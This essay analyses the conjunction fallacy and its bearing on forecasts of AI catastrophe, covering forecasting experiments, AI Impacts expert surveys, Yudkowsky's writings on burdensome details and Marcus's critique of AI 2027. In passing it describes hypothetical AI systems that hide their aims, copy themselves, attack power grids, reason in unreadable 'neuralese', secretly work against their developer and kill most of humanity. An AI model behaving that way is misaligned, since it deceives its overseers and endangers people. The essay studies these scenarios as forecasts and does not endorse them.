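Johnson, Hershey and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), using an experiment that avoids the words "probable" and "and". Yudkowsky summarizes it in his 2006 chapter. Separate groups of Wharton business students, who were due to travel to Bangkok as part of their degree, named the most they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home from Thailand, $13.90 to cover the flights in both directions, and $7.44 to cover the complete trip.

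The widest policy pays out whenever the narrowest one does, and in other cases too, so it should be worth at least as much, but the students valued it at less than half as much. The price someone will pay is not a probability, since a nervous flyer may be buying peace of mind, but the wider policy covers the same flight and should bring at least as much of it. The students' choices were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues also give examples from insurance markets which suggest that the same effects occur when people spend their own money.

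### What a newly learned cause excuses

The forecasters in Istanbul have a good defence. The longer question mentioned an invasion of Poland, which some of them may not have considered when thinking about diplomatic relations. Someone who learns of a new way for an outcome to happen should raise their estimate of that outcome, and the group given the longer question may have done so.

Suppose a forecaster who hears only about the break thinks of a spying scandal, a clash at sea and a few other causes, and puts their total at 0.14%. Another forecaster thinks of the same causes but also hears about Poland. This second forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance and a break in relations a 20% chance if the invasion happens. The combination then has a probability of

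2% × 20% = 0.4%

which is close to what the second group answered. No mistake is needed to explain why this forecaster's answer is higher than the first forecaster's, because the two are working from different information.

But the second forecaster must now also raise the probability of the break. The other causes still contribute 0.14%, so the new estimate is 0.54%. Someone who gives 0.4% to the invasion and the break together, but still gives 0.14% to the break by any route, violates the conjunction rule even if they have learned something new about Poland.

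The defence implies that the first group, which answered the short question, made the error. If 0.4% is a sensible estimate for the invasion and the break together, then 0.14% was far too low for the break alone, because the forecasters had overlooked its most likely cause. On this account, a bare statement of an outcome can be as misleading as a detailed story. Research on the unpacking effect, the finding that listing the ways something can happen tends to raise its judged probability, is consistent with this.

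Professional forecasters may not have overlooked Poland. Its government had imposed martial law in December 1981, seven months before the congress, and newspapers had discussed a Soviet invasion for more than a year. But a person can know about a danger without thinking of it when answering a question about diplomacy. Tversky and Kahneman say that naming a cause tends to raise estimates when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely on its own, and doesn't immediately come to mind when people hear the outcome.

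The oil question gives the defence some support. Mentioning the invasion multiplied the average estimate by 3.4, while mentioning the price rise multiplied it by only 1.6. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because anybody who imagines a 30% drop in oil consumption will think of a price rise without help. A smaller effect for oil is roughly what we would expect if people were only responding to new information. But in that case the price rise should have had almost no effect, because oil prices had risen sharply twice in the previous decade and it is hard to believe that forecasters needed reminding.

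In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told 96 Stanford students about Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. The students ranked five results for his next race from most to least probable, including a mile in under four minutes, a second half-mile in under 1:55, and both together. Every student saw all five, so the combined result couldn't bring anything new to mind. Even so, 76% ranked it above one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both. A fast second half explains a fast mile, and the students seem to have judged how well the two fit together.

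When all five results are on one list, though, the objections about wording apply again, because a student might have taken "under 4 min." to mean a fast mile without a fast second half. Each design therefore has its own weakness: separate groups may have learned different things from the question, and people who see both statements may interpret one in light of the other. Neither objection can explain both sets of results, though two different mechanisms might.

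Tversky and Kahneman could have distinguished these explanations in Istanbul by asking a third group to read about the invasion and the break, then estimate the probability of a break by any route. If the second group had simply learned of a cause, the third group's average should have been at least 0.47%. If the third group's average had been 0.14%, the detail would have inflated the second group's forecast without changing how likely forecasters thought a break was.

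The same reasoning applies to someone reading about an AI catastrophe. In Section 1, the blackout story raised one reader's estimate of the outcome from 3% to 5% because the reader learned that AI systems might attack power grids. That possibility accounts for the two added percentage points, but it is much broader than the story, which might still deserve a probability of only 0.2%. A second story in which another company's system attacks the same grids shouldn't raise the estimate again, because the reader has already counted that possibility. A detail that introduces no new cause, such as the day of the week, shouldn't raise it either.

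Stories about safety can have the same effect in the other direction. Suppose the reader then learns that engineers can restart many power stations by hand, and concludes that this would prevent half of the catastrophes that begin with an attack on the grids. The estimate for that route drops from 2% to 1%, and the estimate for the outcome from 5% to 4%. Both changes are reasonable. But even a person who handles each story correctly will end up with too high an estimate after hearing only about new routes to catastrophe, or too low an estimate after hearing only about safeguards.

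### When machines will do every task and every job

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, also amounted to a larger separate-groups experiment, this time about AI. In October 2023 the group invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 answered, or 15% of those who received the invitation.

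In the survey, 1,714 respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", the point when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and at lower cost than a human. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

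Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The earlier waves used the same definitions. AI Impacts reported the first wave in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Wave | Respondents to the whole survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
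|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers made the most recent of these forecasts in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress, so the forecasts are useful here as evidence of how experts judge, not as current predictions. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of the survey in 2024, but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, when a journal published the paper on the earlier waves.

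Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap between tasks and occupations in the answers respondents typed in, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance that machines would reach the goal, and the median was 20 years for every task and 70 for every occupation. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, and their median probability for the 20-year period was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation.

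The forecasts break a rule of probability only if the two questions are nested. If an occupation is simply a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so the occupations milestone should come first or at the same time. The respondents put it about 70 years after the tasks milestone.

Grace and colleagues describe the gap as surprising and don't know what causes it. They note that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A job may involve more than its individual tasks, such as deciding which task to do next or being responsible for the whole. On a strict reading, "every task" includes deciding what to do next. But some respondents probably didn't read it that strictly, and others may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't. For these respondents, the statements were not nested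 and their answers were consistent.

The questions also differed in their assumptions. Respondents who judged the tasks milestone were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but those who judged occupations were not. The second group's dates might therefore include the risk of delay from a war or a long economic collapse, which the first group's dates left out.

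We can estimate how large that risk would have to be. If doing every task entails doing every occupation, then for any period:

P(every occupation) ≥ P(every task, if no disruption) × P(no disruption)

The median answers for 20 years were 2% and 30%, so the probability of no disruption could be at most 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%, and the average respondent would have to be about 93% sure that something would seriously disrupt science by 2043. The mean answers were closer together, at 12.3% and 34.7%, but they still require about a 65% chance of disruption. These calculations are rough because they combine answers from different people, but very few researchers could have had such a bleak view of the next 20 years, so the missing assumption explains at most a small part of the gap.

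A more promising explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents in that group forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs, and respondents in the tasks group were not asked to think of the hardest task.

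If so, the researchers' answers reverse the Poland result, because an obstacle lowered the estimate here, while a cause raised it in Istanbul. Thinking about obstacles may also have helped people, because an obstacle they had overlooked is a good reason to expect a later date. The group that did so may have given better-considered dates, while the group that judged "every task" may have judged too quickly. We can't tell from the survey which group's dates were better considered.

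Either way, the gap is weak evidence that detailed stories seem too probable, because neither definition is a story and the two don't differ by added detail. It is much better evidence that an expert's forecast depends heavily on how the question is asked. Even when the tasks milestone was defined identically, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years for respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, but after 17 years for those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

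Anyone who relies on only one milestone therefore gets a much more definite picture than the researchers gave. Adamczewski found that news and other reports have quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. When he combined the two and used medians instead of averages, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2073.

### Extinction with and without a cause

The same survey contains a closer parallel to the Poland experiment. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version was about the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this. The second gave a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

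The table gives the 2023 results. The last column comes from the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Version | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

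Extinction from losing control of advanced AI systems is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so the outcome in the second version can't be more probable than the outcome in the first. Stein-Perlman and Grace made this point in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) about the previous wave, in which the mean answers were 15.7% for the first version and 20.5% for the second. They suggested the reversal might be due to noise, because different people answered each version, or to representativeness.

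Chance was a reasonable explanation for the 4.8-point gap in 2022, when only 149 people answered the first version and 162 the second. The gap was less than twice its standard error (a measure of how far a result tends to vary by chance). In 2023 the samples were several times larger, and the gap of 3.2 points was about 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than one survey in a hundred.

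The medians exaggerate the effect, however. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, often 5% or 10%. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose from 47% in the first version to 51% in the second, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Adding a deadline and adding a cause both made the claim narrower, but the mean fell slightly when respondents read "within the next 100 years" and rose when they read about a loss of control. Tversky and Kahneman's account predicts this difference, because a loss of control explains how extinction could happen and a deadline does not. This is only one comparison, though, and people could reasonably have read the question about loss of control differently. "What probability do you put on human inability to control AI causing extinction?" could mean "If we can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", the same conditional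 reading that may have affected the forecasters in Istanbul.

The idea of losing control of AI may also have been new to some respondents, but the evidence on this is mixed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everybody else. Those who had thought about these effects a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. If most of the first group had learned about the danger from the question, their answers should have differed more from those of people who already knew about it.

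The results so far don't show that any respondent contradicted themselves. But nearly all of them had also answered an earlier question, which asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9%. The same people's mean for extinction or severe disempowerment, averaged over the three later versions, was about 17%.

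If extinction and permanent disempowerment are both extremely bad, respondents should have given the wider category at least as high a probability as the narrower one. When the same group gives the narrower claim a higher average, at least some members must have rated it higher. A respondent could do so consistently if they did not think losing power to machines would be extremely bad, or if they expected AI to destroy humanity before it reached human level. These views seem unlikely to account for a gap of eight points.

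The answer format is a better explanation. People who divide 100% among five outcomes have to decide how much to give the good ones, while people who answer one question about extinction don't have to think about good outcomes. This also makes the result a poor test of the effect of details. The result does suggest that experts would have trouble following the conjunction rule on this subject even when one person answers both questions.

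Question format can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that this doesn't undermine the survey's 5%, because someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that nobody seems to have repeated the finding, and that even if it holds up, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

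### Experiments on AI stories

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of detail in a single AI catastrophe story and measured how probable people judged the story or its outcome to be. Three studies come close.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether articles that describe AI systems in human terms change people's views of AI. Participants stated their views before and after reading a packet of articles. One group read a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks, which the experimenters included to check that a single reading session could measurably change opinions. This packet differed from the others in subject and tone, so any change could have come from the warnings themselves rather than their level of detail.

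*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of how convincing AI experts found various "threat models", or accounts of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Comparing different threats doesn't isolate the effect of detail either. The survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This could be because people become more worried as they learn of new routes to catastrophe, or because worried people are more likely to study the subject. It also doesn't fit well with the AI Impacts result that researchers who had hardly thought about the issue gave the usual median.

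The third study came closest to measuring what the Istanbul experiment left out. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports polls in which about 570 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments, including a control, and estimated the likelihood again. Comparing each person's two answers shows directly whether the reading changed their view.

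In the first of the four polls, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. This suggests that learning of a new danger doesn't always raise people's estimates, although some participants may have expected a stronger case for AI risk than the one they read. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy and did no careful analysis of the results. The participants read arguments for expecting a danger, which don't necessarily describe how it would unfold, and they never estimated the probability of a particular story.

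A proper test would combine this design with the one from Istanbul. One group would estimate the probability of the outcome without reading anything, a second would read the blackout story and estimate the probability of that story, and a third would read it and estimate the probability of the outcome by any route. Suppose the first group averaged 5% and the second 8%. If the third group averaged 10%, readers would have learned from the story about a danger they had missed. If the third group also averaged 5%, the details would have made the story seem more probable than the outcome it entails. Running the same test with a story in which humanity survives would show whether details also inflate estimates for good outcomes.

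## Yudkowsky's warnings about detailed futures

Writers who warn against detailed stories of the future often draw on two texts by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He drafted the book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* in 2006, when he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In September 2007 he published a short blog post on the same theme, *Burdensome Details*.

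Yudkowsky makes seven claims about details in the two texts. The table shows what part of each claim would still hold if nobody had ever committed the conjunction fallacy.

| Claim | What would be left |
|---|---|
| 1. An added detail can only lower a story's probability | All of it, though a detail the story already implies costs nothing |
| 2. Support for one part of a package is not support for the package | The advice to ask how we know each detail |
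| 3. Added detail makes futures sound likelier to readers | Nothing |
| 4. Forecasters should cut a two-part prediction by at least a factor of four | Nothing, and the experiments don't support the number either |
| 5. People would pay more to stop one vivid threat than for a defence against all of them | A broad defence is worth more if it works as well and costs the same |
| 6. Detailed reassurances create false safety | A reassurance that needs five conditions fails if one of them fails |
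| 7. Extinction has many possible causes, which futurists neglect | The many causes, but not the neglect |

### Evidence for each detail

Yudkowsky's first claim is the conjunction rule, which implies that no story is more probable than its least probable claim. This would hold even if everybody judged probabilities perfectly. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on this point in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, a May 2006 mailing list message. Fischhoff added that people let the strong links in a story make up for the weak ones. Lawyers exploit this, he wrote, by burying their weakest link near the start of a summation and finishing with claims that nobody would dispute.

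In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky argues that evidence for one part of a story need not support the other parts. He recalls a man who was captivated by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes and have evolved to make advanced civilizations manufacture those black holes. A futurist may have good reasons for thinking that universes replicate, but "this is not support for the package", Yudkowsky writes, because those reasons have no bearing on the black holes or the civilizations.

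Taken literally, that is too strong. Suppose new research raises the probability of Hiding, the first claim in the blackout story, from 40% to 80% and leaves the later steps as likely as before, given the earlier ones. The story's probability then doubles, from 0.2% to 0.4%. The research does support the package, but the package remains very improbable because the other three claims have no new support.

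Evidence for one part of a story can also make the whole story less likely. If a company discovers that its system has been hiding its aims and shuts it down, Hiding becomes almost certain, but the story in which that system goes on to copy itself and cause a blackout becomes almost impossible.

Yudkowsky advises asking of each detail separately, "How do we know this detail?" This is good advice whether or not people commit the conjunction fallacy. But he tells readers to hold up every detail "independently", which could lead them to judge how likely the famine is without assuming the blackout that causes it. The question should be how we know the detail, supposing the rest of the story has happened.

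Not knowing a detail is also no reason to give it a probability near zero. Yudkowsky gives the example of a story in which China refuses to abide by an international agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows, and asks how the storyteller knows it will be China. If five countries were equally likely to be the one that refuses, naming China would divide the story's probability by five. A storyteller who leaves the country open can add up the probabilities for all five. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *burdensome details*, a person needs evidence for any detail they add, but "all the details you make no claim about can be summed over".

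A summary in a later rerun of the post on LessWrong reduces the advice to the much cruder rule that each added detail must feel as though it drives the claim's probability "down towards zero". But a detail that is 98% likely given the rest of the story hardly lowers the probability.

### Whether details persuade, and whether the fallacy survived every test

Yudkowsky's claim that added detail can make a future sound more likely is psychological, so it depends entirely on experiments. The forecasts about Poland are enough to support it, because he says only that detail "can" have this effect.

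A detail makes a story seem more likely only if it fits the rest of the story. Tversky and Kahneman found that people thought "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either of its parts. A catastrophe story with a clumsy or contradictory detail may therefore sound less likely to readers, as it should. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the chapter that no experimental literature yet existed on how people think about existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity. He was extrapolating when he applied the Linda result to stories of extinction, and he called for the missing experiments.

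Yudkowsky was much less cautious about the conjunction fallacy in general, which he said "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". He cited the 2002 paper by Sides and colleagues and the bet on sequences of die rolls as evidence. Sides and colleagues found the error as common in bets as in judgments of probability. But they ran their tests because they saw "legitimate doubts" about the classic demonstrations, over both the meaning of "probability" and how people read the less detailed option.

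The bet likewise shows that people can go wrong without misreading "probable" or "and", but not how many of the students in the Linda experiment had misread the question. The error rate there fell from 85% to 57% when the plain option was worded more clearly, so misreading could well explain some of the original errors.

By 2006, "all experimental tests" was too sweeping. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had reduced the error rate to 13% by asking for counts, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman had published a condition in which the effect disappeared from the group averages. Yudkowsky mentions neither result in his discussion of the fallacy. His claim was close to the truth if it meant only that some people still make the error after every rewording.

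He defended the same position in August 2006, when Richard Loosemore argued on the mailing list that people probably read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". In *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky replied that experimenters had disproved this long ago and that he was reporting "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science". Loosemore had named several psychologists who disagreed, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names on Loosemore's list, found no papers by them on heuristics and biases (the research programme that Tversky and Kahneman founded), and concluded that Loosemore didn't know the field. Yudkowsky was right that experimenters had tested Loosemore's reading, and the study of the internists is good evidence against it. But specialists did disagree about the standard interpretation, and Gigerenzer, one of the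 best-known researchers on mental shortcuts, had been arguing against it for years.

Later research makes the statement harder to defend. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss reopened the argument about the meaning of "and" in the year the chapter appeared, and Tentori and Crupi were still answering them in 2012. The 2021 replication found the effect for Linda but not for James. It is fair to say today that the fallacy is real and that between about one person in ten and about nine in ten commit it, depending on the question.

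In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky also wrote that experiments had "nailed down the standard interpretation", which is that people judge by representativeness. That interpretation has held up less well than the conjunction fallacy itself. People commit the fallacy even when judging imaginary aliens for whom they have no stereotype, and at least one rival theory explains much of the pattern as noise in otherwise sound reasoning.

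### The factor of four

Yudkowsky gives the most specific advice in either text in *Burdensome Details*. He suggests that the forecasters in Istanbul who read about both an invasion of Poland and a break in relations should have been alarmed by the "and" joining the two events and cut their estimate by "a factor of four, at least, according to the experimental details".

The number seems to come from comparing the two groups' averages, which were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Dividing 0.47% by four gives about 0.12%, just low enough to satisfy the conjunction rule.

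If 0.14% was the right probability for the break, "at least" is also justified. The right probability for the invasion and the break together would be 0.14% multiplied by the chance that an invasion had occurred, given a break. If that chance was 50%, the right probability for both was 0.07%, and the forecasters should have divided their answer by 6.7. The gaps were smaller for the other forecasts in the same study. Forecasters rated the longer version 1.6 times as likely as the shorter one for oil consumption and 1.4 times as likely for the flood, so dividing by two would have satisfied the rule in both cases.

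But 0.14% may have been too low, because the forecasters who gave it may have overlooked Poland. If 0.4% was the right estimate for the invasion and the break together, dividing the second group's answer by four would have introduced a large error. Yudkowsky suggests that thinking of possible reasons for a break might have helped the forecasters. Doing so would raise the estimate for the break alone, while dividing by four would lower the estimate for the combination, so a forecaster who did both would correct for the same gap twice.

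A gap between two averages also doesn't measure any one person's error. The whole gap could have come from 23% of the second group taking "and" to mean "if" and answering 25%. In that case, those people should have cut their answers by a factor of well over a hundred, and the others had no such inflation to correct.

Applied as a general rule, the advice can lead to absurd results. Suppose somebody gives a 50% probability to "AI surpasses humans and people keep control of it", 30% to "AI surpasses humans and people lose control of it", and 20% to "AI never surpasses humans". Dividing the first two by four because they contain "and" leaves 12.5% and 7.5%. The third must then rise to 80% for the total to be 100%, so this person would conclude that AI will probably never surpass humans just because the other two predictions contained an "and". The result also depends on wording. "Power fails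 on every continent" is one claim, but anybody can write it as a list of continents joined by "and".

To justify a correction of this kind, researchers would need many two-part forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose forecasters gave 1,000 such predictions a probability of 20% each and only 50 came true. Dividing by four would have been right on average. But some of the overestimate might not come from the forecasts having two parts, so the researchers would also need one-part predictions from the same forecasters. If 100 out of 1,000 of these came true at a stated 20%, ordinary overconfidence would account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of two for the second part. The researchers would also have to check that the factor stays about the same across subjects and probability levels. Even then, using it for AI catastrophe would mean assuming that forecasts about extinction go wrong in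 the same way as forecasts that people have been able to check.

In the same post, Yudkowsky suggests a better method, which is to measure improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and add the bits up. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of subjects thought it more likely that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. If the cut to local governments has an improbability of 1 bit (one in two) and the support for unwed mothers 4 bits (one in 16), the two together have 5 bits, or one in 32. Somebody who averaged them would get 2.5 bits, or about 18%, nearly three times the probability of the support for unwed mothers alone.

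Adding bits is the chain rule in another form, so it works whether or not people commit the fallacy, as long as the bits for each detail are conditional on the details already counted. If Reagan would have supported unwed mothers only as part of a deal to cut other spending, the cut would add almost no bits. A fixed penalty can't work because some details are much less likely than others. Dividing the probability by four adds two bits for every detail, but in the blackout story the rented servers add 0.03 bits, and starting the blackout at 3:14 on a Tuesday morning adds 13.

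### Paying for protection against one threat or all of them

Yudkowsky suggests in the chapter that people might pay more for diplomacy to stop China from starting a nanotechnological war than for a technical defence that would work against any attacker. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is plausible, since the business students offered more to insure one flight than a whole trip.

He adds that the broader defence is more useful because it is vaguer. That follows only if it works as well against China as the diplomacy does. Suppose the total risk of such an attack is 10% and China accounts for half of it. A treaty that prevents 80% of the Chinese attacks removes four percentage points of risk, while a shield that stops 20% of attacks from anywhere removes two. The treaty is worth twice as much, so paying more for it is not a mistake. The comparison was simpler in the insurance experiment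 because the wider policy paid out in full whenever the narrower one did.

For a real case, Yudkowsky cites a complaint that the security expert Bruce Schneier made both before and after a hurricane struck New Orleans in 2005. Schneier said US officials were protecting particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Emergency services are useful after a flood, an explosion or an epidemic, so the argument for funding them is strong even if nobody misjudges probabilities. But the case doesn't show that vivid stories misled the officials, who may have expected more blame for leaving an obvious target unguarded than for responding slowly to a hurricane.

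### Reassurances and neglected causes

Yudkowsky also applies the warning to comforting stories. He describes a reassurance that gives five reasons, A to E, not to worry about a danger, when the failure of any one could lead to extinction. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for the blackout story and doesn't depend on evidence about psychology.

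Yudkowsky's example is a claim that nanotechnological war is no threat because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, prevent it from spreading until a shield exists that can stop every attack, and keep things that way indefinitely. The plan is improbable because every step has to succeed, but humanity might survive even if it fails, for instance because a peaceful country develops the technology first. The plan's improbability is a reason to reject this reassurance, but it doesn't show that a war is likely.

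It also matters whether all five reasons are necessary or any one of them would be enough. If an engineer lists five independent safeguards, any of which would prevent a disaster, and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000, so a longer list makes the reassurance stronger. Yudkowsky's warning applies only when every reason is necessary, and a critic has to establish that before counting them. His further claim, that vivid reassurances inflate people's sense of safety, does depend on experiments. It is as plausible as the matching claim about catastrophe stories, but nobody appears to have tested it on reassurances about AI.

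Yudkowsky's point that extinction could come from many causes, some of them unforeseen, would stand in any case. To show that people neglect such possibilities, he cites 1974 research by Tversky and Kahneman, which found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent events each have a 90% probability, all seven occur 48% of the time. If each has a 10% probability, at least one occurs 52% of the time.

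Scenarios may make this worse. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1983 that judging probability by scenarios favors an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. People would therefore underrate the chance of catastrophe when they imagine a safety plan succeeding step by step, and underrate the chance of safety when they imagine an AI system's takeover plan succeeding in the same way.

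Yudkowsky has less evidence about futurists themselves. He remarks that a list of alternatives makes for "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", which is a good guess about why futurists might leave alternatives out, but he doesn't count how often they do. He also notes that only 44% of new businesses survive four years, perhaps because founders overlooked the many ways to fail. The figure alone can't show this, because founders may know the odds and think the possible reward is worth the risk.

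### Kurzweil and the author's own forecasts

Yudkowsky aimed both texts at futurists in general, including people who shared many of his expectations. In the mailing-list message of May 2006, he applied an early version of the chapter's argument to Ray Kurzweil, who also expected greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* describes how people will merge with their machines. Yudkowsky pointed out that "someone will create AI" is more probable than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain", and wrote that the book "includes far, far too many details to be true".

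Yudkowsky then noticed a weakness in this criticism. Somebody could make the same objection to a detailed physics textbook, so a critic of Kurzweil should choose a particular detail and argue at length that it is wrong. A long textbook very probably contains a mistake somewhere, but that is no reason to doubt its account of gravity, which doesn't depend on every other sentence in the book. Likewise, Kurzweil could be wrong about reverse-engineering the brain and still right that AI is coming, which was Yudkowsky's own view. He explained that the details he had singled out were improbable justifications for predictions he believed.

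He was harsher about his own record. In the chapter he recalls once giving a 90% probability to AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and calls the statement "complete gibberish". According to the message, he learned about research on biases only in 2003 and then threw out all his earlier futurism. Watching for the word "and" would not have caught this mistake, because the forecast is a single claim about a date and its burdensome detail was the narrow range of years.

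Yudkowsky ends the chapter by warning against using such research to win arguments. Every true idea a person finds uncomfortable, he writes, will seem to fit the pattern of some psychological error. He thinks the charge of conjunction fallacy is harder to abuse than most, because it leads the critic to list the details that seem improbable, but he still advises, "do not let the argument become about psychology". A critic of the blackout story who took this advice would focus on the 5% assigned to Blackout and offer evidence about how power grids fail.

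## Gary Marcus's multiplication of the steps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI systems overtake people at every task by the end of 2027 and may then kill almost everyone. In reply, Marcus multiplied the probabilities of the story's steps and got a number very close to zero. The dates of several steps have since passed, so we can compare both the story and the reply with what happened.

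### The story and its authors' claims for it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, led the AI 2027 project. He worked with Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. AI 2027 covers 2025 and 2026 a few months at a time, then 2027 month by month.

AI 2027 imagines an American company, OpenBrain, that in late 2025 trains a system called Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on better algorithms by 50%, and each later system helps build the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers in March. By September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, and it secretly works against the company. In October an employee leaks the warning signs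 to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to continue.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues, AI systems come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, and people stay in control.

The AI 2027 team called the scenario its best guess and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy", but it also described the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and did not think the exact story was likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vaguer claims are more likely to be true and that the team had to fill in details it considered improbable. One was what the AI systems would want, and he recalled giving the team's choice a probability of only about 10% or 20%. If that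 is its probability given the rest of the story, leaving this detail open would make the whole story five to ten times as probable.

The year in the title is also easy to misread. AI 2027 is named for the likeliest single year in its forecast, which is different from the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. A forecaster might give superhuman AI a 4% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the other 45% covering later years and never. The likeliest year is then 2027, but there is an 83% chance that superhuman AI will not arrive that year, and the median falls in 2030.

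Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move faster in only about a fifth of possible futures.

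AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the earlier forecast's most likely year with a newer median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

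### Eight steps at one in twenty

Marcus mostly welcomed AI 2027's aim of making people take AI risks seriously, but he called the story a work of fiction built from longshots. His examples included making AI systems reliable, particular political choices, the motives of future machines, and people giving up without a fight. Another was "neuralese", the story's name for reasoning in long strings of numbers that people can't read.

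He then supposed that the story needed eight such steps. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent "for simplicity". He didn't say which eight he meant. The calculation is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05⁸

or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of our all being replaced within a decade by tame, human-like creatures in glorified cages, as the race ending describes, was "indistinguishable from zero".

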